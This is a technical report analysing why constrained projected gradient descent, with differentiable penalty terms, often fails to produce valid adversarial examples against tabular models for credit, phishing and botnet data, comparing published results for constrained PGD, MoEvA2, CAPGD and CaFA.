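# Why differentiable penalties fail to enforce feature constraints in gradient attacks on tabular models

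## What makes a changed table row a valid adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Early research on such inputs dealt with images. Many models in banking, medicine and network security instead work on tables, where each input is a row, such as a loan application, and each column, or feature, holds one value, such as the loan amount. An attack on a tabular model must change the row so that the model misclassifies it but the row still obeys the rules of its domain. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) builds such an attack from projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack on image models. This constrained PGD follows the gradient of the model's error minus a penalty for every broken rule, but many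 of the rows it produces still break the rules.

Images have almost no constraints. A pixel can take any brightness in a fixed range, whatever its neighbours hold, so a photograph with every pixel shifted by one per cent is still a photograph, and viewers still see the same thing in it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore limited their attack only by distance from the original image, choosing the allowed changes to capture what looks similar to people. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) notes that the only other step needed is to clip each pixel to its range.

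The values in a loan application depend on one another. For a loan L at a monthly interest rate R over T months, the monthly instalment is

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

so a loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months costs 332.14 dollars a month. Suppose an attack lowers the loan to 9,000 dollars and leaves the rest of the row alone. Every value is ordinary by itself, but no such loan exists, because its instalment would be 298.93 dollars. A smaller change does not help. The instalment on 9,999 dollars is 332.11, and the row is still wrong.

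A contradictory row may also be useless to the attacker. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) assume that a monitoring system around the model checks the rules and quarantines any input that breaks them. Attacks built for images can fail such a check badly. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), one such attack set the connection state, a categorical feature of network traffic, to values as high as 247,739, which correspond to no state.

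### Four kinds of feature constraint

A feature constraint is a rule that the values in a row must obey, and a changed row is valid if it satisfies every constraint. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts constraints into four kinds: immutable features, limits, types and relations. The examples here come from three datasets, which cover loans, phishing addresses and botnet traffic (a botnet is a network of hijacked computers).

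An immutable feature is one that the attacker cannot change. In the credit data, these are the 19 features that the lender, Lending Club, controls. In the botnet data, the attacker can change only the traffic it sends, so 324 features are immutable. The description of the phishing data lists no immutable features.

A feature's limits are the lowest and highest values it may take. For the credit data, Simonetto and colleagues set the limits to the extremes in the training rows. The share of digits in a web address lies between 0 and 1 by definition. For botnet traffic, the total duration of connections must stay within the range found in real traffic.

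A feature's type determines which values within its limits are valid. The number of dots in a web address and the number of TCP connections in a minute of traffic must be whole numbers. One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature in the credit data into one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A row with 0.6 in one of these columns and 0.4 in another doesn't belong to any category.

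Relations, such as the instalment formula, tie features to each other. In the phishing data, a hostname cannot be longer than the address that contains it, and if "http" occurs in the address, the number of slashes must be above zero. In the botnet data, a packet carries at most 1,500 bytes, so 87 packets can carry at most 130,500. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) constructs an attack row with 87 packets and 112,404 bytes, or 1,292 bytes per packet, which satisfies this limit.

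A single row can be invalid in more than one way. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing page whose yes-or-no feature for sending mail is 0.5, which violates the feature's type. The same row says that 100% of the page's links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which violates the relation between those two features. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 covered immutable features, 28 covered relations and only 13 covered every class of constraint, counting limits and types as one class.

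A row can be valid in this sense and still be impossible. Simonetto's doctoral thesis calls satisfying the constraints a necessary condition for an example to occur in reality. The condition is not sufficient, because the written rules may be incomplete, and a row can satisfy all of them without corresponding to a real page or loan.

### The credit, phishing and botnet data

The credit data (LCLD) come from Lending Club's public loan records. About a fifth of the loans ended in default. The model predicts whether a borrower will repay or default, and the attacker wants it to accept an application that it would otherwise reject. Simonetto and colleagues removed some of the 151 original columns, including all those with information that a lender could not have at the time of the request.

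Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020), in *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection*, assembled the phishing data (URL) from 11,430 web addresses, half of them fraudulent. The dataset has 87 features: 56 from the address itself, 24 from the page's content and 7 from outside services such as Google's index. The attacks use 63 features, probably leaving out the page-content ones, since 56 plus 7 is 63. The attacker wants a phishing address to pass as legitimate.

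The botnet data (CTU-13) record traffic on a Czech university's network. Chernikova and Oprea grouped the connections in each one-minute window by port, the number that identifies a network service, with one group for each of 17 common ports and one for all other ports. For each group they computed totals, minimums and maximums of bytes, packets and duration. The attacker wants infected traffic to look benign and can only add connections. Each added connection raises several totals and may change a minimum or maximum, so a realistic change alters many columns together.

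| Data | Rows | Features | Immutable | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1,220,092 | 47 | 19 | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 63 | none named | 14 (7 linear, 7 if-then) |
| Botnet | 198,128 | 756 | 324 | 360 (326 linear, 34 non-linear) |

A linear relation only adds features up after multiplying each by a fixed number; the instalment formula, with its product and powers, is non-linear.

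This table follows the 2021 paper, and other published counts sometimes differ. For the credit data, both 2024 papers list 28 features in a table but 47 in the text of an appendix. The 28 probably counts each categorical feature once, before one-hot encoding splits it. The 94 limits in the 2021 paper match the count of 47, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The number of relations also varies. *TabularBench* lists 9 in its table and 10 in its appendix, and *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses 6 on a later version of the data. Different papers' results on "the credit data" may therefore depend on slightly different rules.

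For the other two datasets, the totals match and only the labels differ. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* describes all 14 phishing relations as linear in its main text, but its appendix lists the same seven linear and seven if-then rules as the 2021 paper. It also describes all 360 botnet relations as linear, possibly because a cap on bytes per packet, which is a non-linear ratio, becomes linear when both sides are multiplied by the number of packets. This report uses the split into 326 and 34 from here on because it adds up to 360 and is more detailed.

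### Scaling features to the range 0 to 1

Loan amounts run to tens of thousands while interest rates are fractions, so a distance computed on raw values would depend almost entirely on the loan amount. Simonetto and colleagues therefore assume that features are scaled to the range 0 to 1. The usual way to do this is to subtract each feature's minimum and divide by the difference between its maximum and minimum.

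Scaling makes distances comparable but can obscure relations between features, such as the rule that a hostname can't be longer than the address containing it. If hostnames range from 5 to 205 characters and whole addresses from 10 to 1,010, scaling both to between 0 and 1 turns a 45-character hostname into 0.2 and a 110-character address into 0.1. The scaled hostname is larger than the scaled address even though the row is valid, so an attack has to check the rule in the original units or rewrite it for the scaled ones.

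The perturbation budget, ε, is the greatest distance allowed between the original row and the changed one. All the papers on constrained PGD use the L2 distance on these datasets, which is the square root of the sum of the squared feature changes. Two rows of n scaled features can be at most √n apart, which is 6.86 for the credit data, with its 47 features, and about 27.5 for the botnet data. The 2021 experiments used an ε of 0.2 for credit and 4 for botnet traffic, and the 2024 experiments used 0.5 throughout. Flipping a single scaled yes-or-no feature moves the row a distance of 1, so an attack with a budget of 0.2 or 0.5 can change that feature to a fraction but not to its other valid value.

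### Projected gradient descent

PGD needs full access to the model. It starts from the original row, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the loss rises when that feature rises. In a tabular attack this covers the mutable features only.
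2. Rescale the gradient, by its signs or by its length.
3. Multiply the result by a step size α and add it to the row.
4. If the row has left the budget, project it back, that is, move it to the nearest point inside.

With signs, as Mądry and colleagues write it, one round is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

where x(t) is the row after t rounds, y its correct label, ∇L the gradient and Π the projection. Take a gradient of (3, −4, 0). Its signs are (1, −1, 0), so the first two features move by the same amount however different their slopes. The alternative, which *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) uses, divides the gradient by its L2 length, here 5, and gives (0.6, −0.8, 0). The steeper feature then moves further.

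Projection also ignores what the features represent, such as instalments or packet sizes. If the budget ε is 0.2 and the total change so far is (0.24, −0.32), the L2 distance is 0.4, twice the budget, so projection halves both changes to (0.12, −0.16). Shrinking the changes can break a relation between features even if the row satisfied it before projection.

PGD's reputation comes from results on images. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other attacks relying on gradients alone would be unlikely to do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. The image experiments treated every point within the budget as valid, but on a table most of those points are invalid,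 and an equality such as the instalment formula restricts valid rows to a thin surface.

### Measuring success

Simonetto and colleagues report three rates in the 2021 paper, each as a percentage of the original rows attacked (4,000 for credit and 389 for botnet traffic). C is the share for which the attack found a row that satisfied the constraints within the budget. M is the share for which it found a row that fooled the model, whether or not that row was valid. C&M is the share for which a single row did both.

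Only C&M, the share of rows that both satisfy the constraints (C) and fool the model (M), measures whether an attack succeeds. A program that returns every row unchanged scores 100% on C, because real rows satisfy the constraints. Plain PGD scored 100% on M against the botnet model without producing one valid example. C&M is at most the smaller of C and M, but it can't be calculated from them alone. If an attack satisfies the constraints on 60% of rows and fools the model only on the other 40%, C is 60%, M is 40% and C&M is 0%.

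The 2024 papers instead use robust accuracy, the share of malicious rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A lower value means a stronger attack. An invalid row counts as a failed attack, as if the attacker had submitted the original row. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 phishing addresses correctly, and an attack finds valid adversarial examples for 14 of those 70. The attack's success rate is 20%, and robust accuracy falls from 70% to 56%. If all 14 examples had broken a constraint, robust accuracy would have stayed at 70%. Robust accuracy can therefore stay unchanged either because the model resists the attack or because the attack cannot produce valid rows.

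Ignoring the constraints also distorts comparisons between models. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues evaluated more than 200 models with attacks that respected the constraints and attacks that did not. Among models with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to the two kinds of attack.

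## How constrained PGD turns constraints into penalty terms

Before changing PGD itself, Simonetto and colleagues tried to correct its output. They passed each result to Gurobi, an optimisation solver, which looked for a valid row close to that result and within the budget. Either Gurobi found none, or the model classified the corrected row correctly, so the correction had undone the attack. They concluded that an attack must account for the constraints while it searches. Constrained PGD does this by turning each constraint into a penalty term and subtracting it from the loss. The penalty term is a function that equals zero when the constraint holds and grows with the violation.

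Users of the attack only write down the constraints, and the software translates them into penalty terms. MoEvA2, an evolutionary attack from the same paper, uses the same terms but needs no gradients.

### The constraint grammar

The constraints follow a small formal grammar with two levels. A numeric expression, ψ, is a constant c, a feature f, the value xᵢ that a feature had in the original row, or two expressions with +, −, × or ÷ between them. A constraint, ω, compares two expressions, restricts a feature to a list of values, or links two smaller constraints with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨):

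ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

Here ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >, and ⊕ for any of the four arithmetic operations.

Because the grammar includes original values, it can also describe what the attacker can do. A botnet's operator can add connections but not remove them, which becomes f ≥ xᵢ, and an immutable feature satisfies f = xᵢ. The grammar has no "if … then", but "or" can replace it. The phishing rule about "http" and slashes becomes "the number of 'http' is at most 0, or the number of slashes is above 0".

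The grammar also has no power operator, although the instalment formula contains (1 + R)^T. According to the documentation of TabularBench, the software behind the 2024 benchmark of that name, the term T in the credit data can only be 36 or 60 months. A product of 36 or 60 factors could therefore replace the power. The software also lets users define their own operators.

### Penalties and their gradients

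The first two columns of this table give the translation that Simonetto and colleagues published, and the other columns follow by differentiation. Here a and b are numeric expressions, p and q are the penalties for constraints A and B, and abs is the absolute value.

| Constraint | Penalty | Gradient | Zero where | Undefined where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | p + q | ∇p + ∇q | both hold with room to spare, or ∇p and ∇q cancel | ∇p or ∇q is undefined |
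| A or B | min(p, q) | that of the smaller penalty | either holds with room to spare | p = q but their gradients differ |
| a is one of b₁, …, bₖ | smallest abs(a − bᵢ) | ±(∇a − ∇bᵢ) for the nearest bᵢ | nowhere | a equals some bᵢ or lies midway between two neighbours |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | ∇a − ∇b if a > b | a < b | a = b |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ) | ∇a − ∇b if a > b − τ | a < b − τ | a = b − τ |
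| a = b | abs(a − b) | ∇a − ∇b if a > b, ∇b − ∇a if a < b | nowhere | a = b |

"Nowhere" is correct provided that the two sides of the constraint don't rise at the same rate. Constraints with ≥ or > can be rewritten with ≤ or < by swapping the two sides. The published translation has no row for ≠, but a ≠ b can be written as "a < b or a > b".

The τ in the strict inequality is a tiny positive number. Without it, a row with a = b would have a penalty of zero and pass as valid. For the phishing rule, the penalty is the smaller of max(0, number of "http") and max(0, τ − number of slashes). An address with one "http" and no slash therefore has a penalty of only min(1, τ) = τ. The gradient with respect to the number of slashes is still −1, but the penalty disappears as soon as that number reaches τ. A count of 0.001 slashes can bring the penalty to zero, and rounding it to a whole number breaks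 the rule again.

When both sides of a comparison are linear, the penalty's gradient is constant wherever the constraint is broken. If a hostname has 45 characters and the whole address has 40, the penalty is 5 and its gradient is (1, −1). If the hostname is 0.01 characters too long, the penalty is 0.01 but the gradient is the same. The gradient gives the direction back to validity but not the distance, which is one reason an attack can repeatedly overshoot an equality.

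When an expression is non-linear, the gradient depends on the row and on how the user wrote the constraint. For example, an attack row with 87 packets and 139,200 bytes has 1,600 bytes per packet, which exceeds the limit of 1,500. If the constraint is written as bytes ÷ packets ≤ 1,500, the penalty is 100 and its gradient is about 0.0115 for bytes and −18.4 for packets. If the constraint is written as bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets, the penalty is 8,700 and its gradient is 1 for bytes and −1,500 for packets. Both versions accept the same rows, but the second penalty is 87 times as large.

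An inequality penalty and its gradient are both zero while the constraint holds. For example, a hostname one character shorter than its address has the same penalty as one 500 characters shorter. Constrained PGD starts from the original row, which satisfies every constraint, so if a dataset has only inequality constraints, the first step is the same as in plain PGD. The penalty starts to act only after a step has broken a constraint.

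Equalities behave differently because their penalties have no flat part. A row that satisfies an equality exactly sits at the sharp point of the absolute value, where the gradient is undefined and both PyTorch and TensorFlow return zero. Real rows may miss that point slightly. For the 10,000-dollar loan, the instalment formula gives 332.1431 dollars, but a lender that bills in whole cents records 332.14. The residual, the difference between the two sides, is 0.003 dollars, which is enough to give the penalty its full slope. TabularBench includes an equality operator with a tolerance, so such a row can still count as valid.

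### The objective and the update rule

Constrained PGD looks for the change δ, within the perturbation budget ε, that maximises

l(h(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ)

where l is the loss, h the model, x the original row and y its correct label. The sum runs over the constraints. No penalty has a coefficient, so every penalty weight is 1.

This objective doesn't require the row to be valid. Suppose the best valid row within the budget has a loss of 1.5, and an invalid row has a loss of 3 and a total penalty of 1. The invalid row scores 3 - 1 = 2, which is higher than the valid row's 1.5. Even a perfect search would then return an invalid row, unless the penalties had larger weights.

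The 2021 update rule adds two things to PGD, the gradients of the penalties and a repair step R, which overwrites feature values so that a constraint holds:

x(t+1) = Π[ R( x(t) + α · sgn( ∇l(h(x(t)), y) − Σ ∇penalty(x(t), ωᵢ) ) ) ]

The step size α and the projection Π are the same as in plain PGD. The gradient again covers only the mutable features, so a penalty that links a mutable feature to an immutable one can change only the mutable feature.

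### Two updates on a small example

Suppose a row of botnet traffic has two features, a and b, which are the durations of the shortest and longest connections in a minute, as fractions of that minute. The only constraint is a ≤ b. The original row is (0.40, 0.41), the budget is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the gradient of the loss be (0.6, −0.8) everywhere, and let the attack divide each gradient by its L2 norm.

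At the original row the constraint holds, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. The loss gradient already has length 1, and the first update moves the row by (0.06, −0.08) to (0.46, 0.33). The shortest connection now lasts longer than the longest one. The second update starts from this invalid row:

1. The penalty is 0.46 − 0.33 = 0.13, and its gradient is (1, −1).
2. Subtracting this from the loss gradient gives (0.6, −0.8) − (1, −1) = (−0.4, 0.2).
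3. The result has length 0.447, so rescaling gives (−0.894, 0.447).
4. Multiplying by the step size and adding the result to the row gives (0.371, 0.375).
5. The constraint holds, so the repair step changes nothing.
6. The row is 0.046 from the original, well within the budget, so projection changes nothing either.

The second update makes the row valid again, but it leaves only 0.01 of the 0.10 that the first update added to the loss. The penalty is flat again at (0.371, 0.375), so a third update repeats the first move and breaks the constraint.

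Rescaling by signs makes the example worse. The first update moves the row to (0.50, 0.31). In the second, the signs of (−0.4, 0.2) are (−1, 1), so the row returns to (0.40, 0.41). With a fixed step size, the attack would alternate forever between the original row and the invalid one, and the number of updates would determine whether the final row is valid. As *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) points out, constrained PGD returns the final row even if an earlier one was better.

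The example also depends on the loss gradient being about as long as the penalty gradient. If the loss gradient at the invalid row were (3, −4), subtracting (1, −1) would leave (2, −3), and the second update would move the row further from validity.

### Which penalties stay out of the gradient

Simonetto and colleagues (2021) describe differentiating only the convex penalties and leaving the remaining constraints to the repair step. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Small steps against the gradient of a convex penalty can't get stuck above its minimum, because the gradient is zero only where the penalty is lowest. A non-convex penalty can have a zero gradient at other rows too. The constraint a × b = 1, for example, has a penalty of 1 at a = b = 0, but the gradient there is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

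The penalty for a linear comparison is always convex, and so is a sum of convex penalties. The penalties for "or" and for lists of values usually aren't. If a penalty is convex, any row midway between two valid rows is also valid. The penalty for the loan term is therefore not convex, since 36 and 60 months are valid but 48 is not. The penalty for the packet size limit is convex if the user writes the limit with multiplication, which makes it linear, but not if they write it as a ratio.

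By this description, the gradient includes at least the linear relations, which make up 3 of the 10 constraints in the credit data and 326 of the 360 in the botnet data. For the phishing data, on which the 2021 paper didn't test constrained PGD, it would include 7 of the 14 constraints and leave out the if-then rules. The restriction makes the penalties easier to handle but not the neural network's loss, which can still have many separate peaks.

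However, the paper is inconsistent about this. In the introduction to the IJCAI 2022 version, Simonetto and colleagues write that differentiable constraints go into the loss and non-differentiable ones go to post-processing. In the method section, they use convexity as the criterion instead. The penalty for the instalment formula has a gradient almost everywhere but is not convex, so the formula belongs in the loss by the first criterion and in post-processing by the second.

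Their explanation of the botnet results also suggests that the gradient includes more constraints than the method section allows. They write that the 360 constraints add 360 terms to the function that the attack differentiates, and 34 of those constraints are non-linear. This is consistent with the method section if the 34 are packet-size limits written in the form that uses multiplication. Otherwise, the experiments differentiated constraints that the method section excludes.

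### How the later descriptions and the software differ

Two later papers, the 2023 preprint and the 2024 paper *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe constrained PGD differently. Their titles are almost the same, but their methods and results differ.

| | 2021 paper | 2023 preprint | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the loss | convex ones | all | all |
| Rescaling of the gradient | by signs | by L2 length | none in the formula |
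| Order | repair, then projection | projection, then repair | projection, then repair |
| What repair does | fixes non-convex constraints, no method given | rounds whole-number features and enforces f = ψ | enforces f = ψ |
| Updates per row | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The preprint gives the fullest account of how the attack treats the four kinds of constraint. Simonetto and colleagues mask the gradient for immutable features, clip values to their limits and round whole-number features. They use penalties for relations between features. If a relation has the form f = ψ, such as the instalment formula, a repair step also computes ψ from the other features and writes the result into f. The step does not repair other relations, because fixing one could break another, so an if-then rule depends entirely on its penalty. If the 2021 attack had used the same repair step while leaving non-convex penalties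 out of the gradient, nothing would have enforced such a rule.

The order of repair and projection also matters. Projection moves the row in a straight line towards the original row, which is valid. If a constraint has a convex penalty, every row between two rows that satisfy it also satisfies it, so projection can't break the constraint once it holds. Projection can break the other constraints, which are the ones the repair step has just fixed in the 2021 version. Suppose an address originally has 3 dots and the repair step changes the number to 4. If projection then halves all changes, the address has 3.5 dots, which isn't a whole number.

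When repair comes last, it can instead push the row outside the budget. TabularBench's documentation for CAPGD, the successor to constrained PGD, lists a default margin of 0.05 for ε, probably to leave room for this.

The 2024 paper is unclear about whether constrained PGD includes a repair step. Simonetto and colleagues include the repair step, R, in the formula for constrained PGD, but a page later they present it as a new part of CAPGD. The results suggest that the 2023 and 2024 experiments did not run the same attack. Both papers test RLN, a neural network for tabular data, with a budget of 0.5, ten updates and the same schedule of step sizes. On the phishing data, constrained PGD reduces RLN's robust accuracy to 21.7% in the 2023 preprint but only to 92.8% in the 2024 paper. On the credit data, the figures are 1.9% and 68.3%.

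A missing repair step could explain part of the gap on the credit data, but probably not the gap on the phishing data. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair at each update from CAPGD, RLN's robust accuracy on the phishing data rose only from 12.6% to 12.7%. A missing rescaling step is a more likely cause, because a small gradient hardly moves the row without rescaling. The 2024 formula shows no rescaling, though the program may still perform it.

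For the 2021 experiments, the group extended the PGD attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, and published the result as a replication package. They also released the two 2021 attacks as an installable package, which PyPI's *Constrained attacks* describes as supporting linear and non-linear constraints. It is unclear from that description whether the non-linear constraints enter the gradient or are handled in the repair step. The group's TabularBench is separate software built on PyTorch, so its design is only indirect evidence about the 2021 attack.

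TabularBench's documentation fits the later accounts, in which every relation has a penalty in the loss. TabularBench can turn violations into losses and compute their gradients, and its constraint operators include "or", whose penalty is usually not convex. TabularBench's *Attacks* names the component that computes each constraint's loss for developers of new attacks, and these descriptions don't limit that component to convex constraints. The repair function works as the preprint describes. Given the constraint that the first feature equals the sum of the other two, it changes the row (3, 4, 5) to (9, 4, 5).

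The formulas in all three papers add up the penalties without coefficients, and the parameters that TabularBench lists for CAPGD don't include a penalty weight. Users can change the loss function, the number of updates and the repair settings, but none of the listed parameters directly makes one constraint count more than another.

The units CAPGD uses for the penalties are less certain. It probably converts each row back to original units first, because it takes a scaler as an input and TabularBench's example of a constraint gradient uses the phishing data in original units. The 2021 paper defines constraints on scaled features, but relations such as the instalment formula no longer hold as written once the features are scaled.

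Converting scaled features back to their original units multiplies each feature's gradient by its range. If a feature has a range of 200, changing its scaled value by 0.01 changes its original value by 2, so the gradient for the scaled feature is 200 times as large. For example, hostnames might range from 5 to 205 characters and addresses from 10 to 1,010. When a hostname is longer than its address, the gradient of the penalty is (1, −1) in characters but (200, −1,000) in scaled features. Normalized to unit length, the scaled gradient is about (0.20, −0.98), so the attack corrects the row almost entirely by lengthening the address.

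A constraint's units also implicitly weight its penalty. Dividing both sides of the hostname constraint by 1,000 doesn't change which rows are valid, but it shortens the scaled gradient from about 1,020 to 1.02. If the loss gradient has length 5, this change takes the penalty from determining the direction of the step almost alone to only adjusting it.

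## How often constrained PGD produced valid examples

In the 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues attacked two small neural networks, one for the credit data and one for the botnet data. The credit network is a much weaker classifier. It correctly ranks a defaulted loan against a repaid one 72% of the time, while the botnet network correctly ranks a botnet row against a benign one 99.7% of the time. The perturbation budget was 0.2 for credit and 4 for botnet traffic. The table gives the share of original rows on which each attack succeeded, out of 4,000 for credit and 389 for botnet traffic.

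| Data | Attack | Satisfied the constraints (C) | Fooled the model (M) | Both (C&M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Plain PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Credit | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit | Constrained PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Credit | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnet | Plain PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | Constrained PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
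| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the credit data, adding the penalties and the repair step raised C from 0 to 61.68% and barely lowered M, with constrained PGD fooling the model on 881 rows and plain PGD on 888. On the botnet data, the same additions cut M from 100% to 17.57% and produced no valid rows.

MoEvA2 found valid adversarial examples within the same budgets for 97.48% of the credit rows and every botnet row. PGD's weakness on the credit data was not only due to constraints. Even when it could ignore them, plain PGD fooled the model on only 22.20% of rows, although a fooling example existed within the budget for at least 97.48%. Any explanation of the credit results therefore has to cover PGD's search for fooling examples as well as the penalties.

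The solver found a valid row close to PGD's result for every botnet row but for only 2.43% of the credit rows, and none of them fooled the model.

### Valid rows and fooling rows in the credit data

The rates for constrained PGD on credit can show whether validity and fooling the model go together only if C and M describe the same candidate rows. They don't for MoEvA2, which returns a population of candidates for each original row. Its C was 100% and its M was 99.90%, so with a single candidate per row, C&M would also have been 99.90%. It was 97.48%. For the 2.42% of rows that make up the difference, MoEvA2 found one candidate that was valid and another that fooled the model, but none that did both.

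Constrained PGD probably avoids this complication because it starts from the original row and returns one result. If the evaluation had also counted the starting and intermediate rows, C would be 100% instead of 61.68%, because the original row always satisfies the constraints. With one candidate per row, the three rates divide the 4,000 credit rows as follows.

| | Fooled the model | Did not fool the model | Total |
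|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 394 | 2,073 | 2,467 |
| Invalid | 487 | 1,046 | 1,533 |
| Total | 881 | 3,119 | 4,000 |

Of the rows that fooled the model, 44.7% were valid (9.85 / 22.03), compared with 66.5% of the rows that did not fool it. If validity and fooling were independent, 13.6% of rows (0.6168 × 0.2203), or 544, would have been valid and fooled the model. The actual number was 394. Chance would typically move this count by about 13 rows, so it does not explain the shortfall of 150.

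This suggests that changes that fool the credit model also tend to violate the feature constraints. The rates are not enough to determine why. The penalties and the loss may push a row in opposite directions, or the attack may barely change some rows, which then stay valid and correctly classified.

The most common failure was a valid row that did not fool the model, which happened in 2,073 rows. Only 487 rows fooled the model but broke a constraint. Repairing all 487 without changing the model's prediction would raise the success rate only to 22.03%.

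If C and M did come from different candidates after all, the comparison with independence would fail. It would still be true that, among the rows for which the attack found a fooling example, it found one that was also valid in 44.7%.

### Longer runs, larger budgets and extra constraints

More updates hardly helped constrained PGD. On the credit data, its success rate was 8.88% after 500 updates, 9.85% after 1,000 and 10.75% after 2,000, so each doubling added fewer than 40 successes out of 4,000 rows. On the botnet data, its success rate stayed at zero, while MoEvA2's rose from 12.92% after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500.

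A larger perturbation budget did not help either. Simonetto and colleagues report that constrained PGD's success on the credit data levelled off at an ε of 0.1, half the budget in the main experiment. On the botnet data, they found similar results for budgets from 0.5 to 8.

Constrained PGD, however, never succeeded on the credit data after Simonetto and colleagues added constraints as a defence and retrained the model. The defence adds features to the data, each computed from two existing ones. A new feature is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise, and a constraint requires it to keep matching that definition. MoEvA2 still succeeded on 80.43% of rows against the retrained model.

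Flipping any of the new features would exceed the budget, so they must all keep their values. The two features that determine each one must then either both stay on the same side of their averages or both cross. MoEvA2 could usually find a row that met this condition, but constrained PGD never did. The new rule has no useful gradient, so constrained PGD can only enforce it in the repair step.

### Five models in the 2024 comparison

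*Constrained Adaptive Attack*, by Simonetto and colleagues, tests constrained PGD again on five neural network architectures designed for tabular data. It sets ε to 0.5 for every dataset and allows 10 updates instead of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of malicious rows each model classified correctly before and after the attack. Invalid rows count as failed attacks.

| Model | Phishing | Credit | Botnet |
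|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 91.9 | 69.5 → 69.5 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 92.8 | 68.3 → 68.3 | 97.8 → 97.8 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 90.7 | 67.0 → 67.0 | 95.1 → 95.1 |
| STG | 93.3 → 93.3 | 66.4 → 66.4 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 88.5 | 67.4 → 67.4 | 96.1 → 96.1 |

Constrained PGD reduced accuracy by 0 to 4.9 points on the phishing dataset and by 0.1 to 3.7 points on a dataset about the survival of intensive-care patients. It did not reduce accuracy on the credit and botnet datasets. Across all four datasets and five random seeds, it succeeded on 132 rows, counting each row once per model fooled. Its successor, CAPGD, succeeded on the same 132 and on 6,597 more.

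The models' robustness cannot explain the credit results, because MoEvA2 cut accuracy on that data to 0.8% for both RLN and TabNet with the same budget.

It is harder to say why constrained PGD succeeded on 9.85% of credit rows in 2021 and on none in 2024. The 2024 run had a larger budget, which should have helped, but it was a hundred times shorter and used different models, and the attack may have changed.

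The 2024 paper reports only robust accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the failed rows broke a constraint and how many did not fool the model. Only the 2021 paper reports these rates separately for the credit and botnet data.

### An independent run with mined constraints

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared their own attack, CaFA, with constrained PGD, which they ran using Simonetto and colleagues' published code. They gave the penalties a weight of 0.1 instead of the published formula's implicit weight of 1. Their three datasets are also different. The phishing data are a separate collection of 10,000 websites with 10 features, the bank data describe customers who may buy a service, and the adult data describe people whose income may exceed a threshold.

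A program mined the relations between features from the training data as denial constraints, each of which forbids a certain combination of comparisons between two rows. Ben-Tov and colleagues kept 5,000 of these constraints per dataset. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs of 1,000 test rows each.

| Data | Constrained PGD: fooled the model | Constrained PGD: valid | Constrained PGD: both | Plain PGD: both | MoEvA2: both |
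|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99.36 | 3.70 | 3.40 | 0.30 | 43.46 |
| Bank | 100 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 4.93 | 8.8 |
| Adult | 100 | 25.53 | 25.36 | 3.50 | 20.5 |

The penalties again helped, most of all on the adult data, where they raised the joint rate from 3.50% to 25.36%. Constrained PGD did slightly better than MoEvA2 on the bank and adult data, but on every dataset more than 74% of its rows were invalid.

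The pattern is the reverse of the 2021 credit results, where most rows were valid and few fooled the model. The settings probably explain much of this. Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed each feature to change by up to 100 and ran 100 steps of size 1, so a feature could reach the edge of the budget only on the last step, and projection never had to pull it back. The penalties had only a tenth of their usual weight. The runs also used early stopping, and if the attack stopped as soon as the model made a mistake, later updates could not restore validity.

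Almost every row fooled the model, so the joint rate has to be close to the validity rate. These results therefore can't show whether there is a tension between fooling the model and validity in the credit data.

The mined constraints are also imperfect. The full set held for 95.4% of real test rows in phishing, 88.3% in bank and 84.7% in adult, so some of the "invalid" attack rows may have been possible. The constraints also miss some violations. When Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately broke known rules in real bank rows, the constraints caught 75.1% of the violations. Neither error is large enough to explain validity rates of 4% to 26%.

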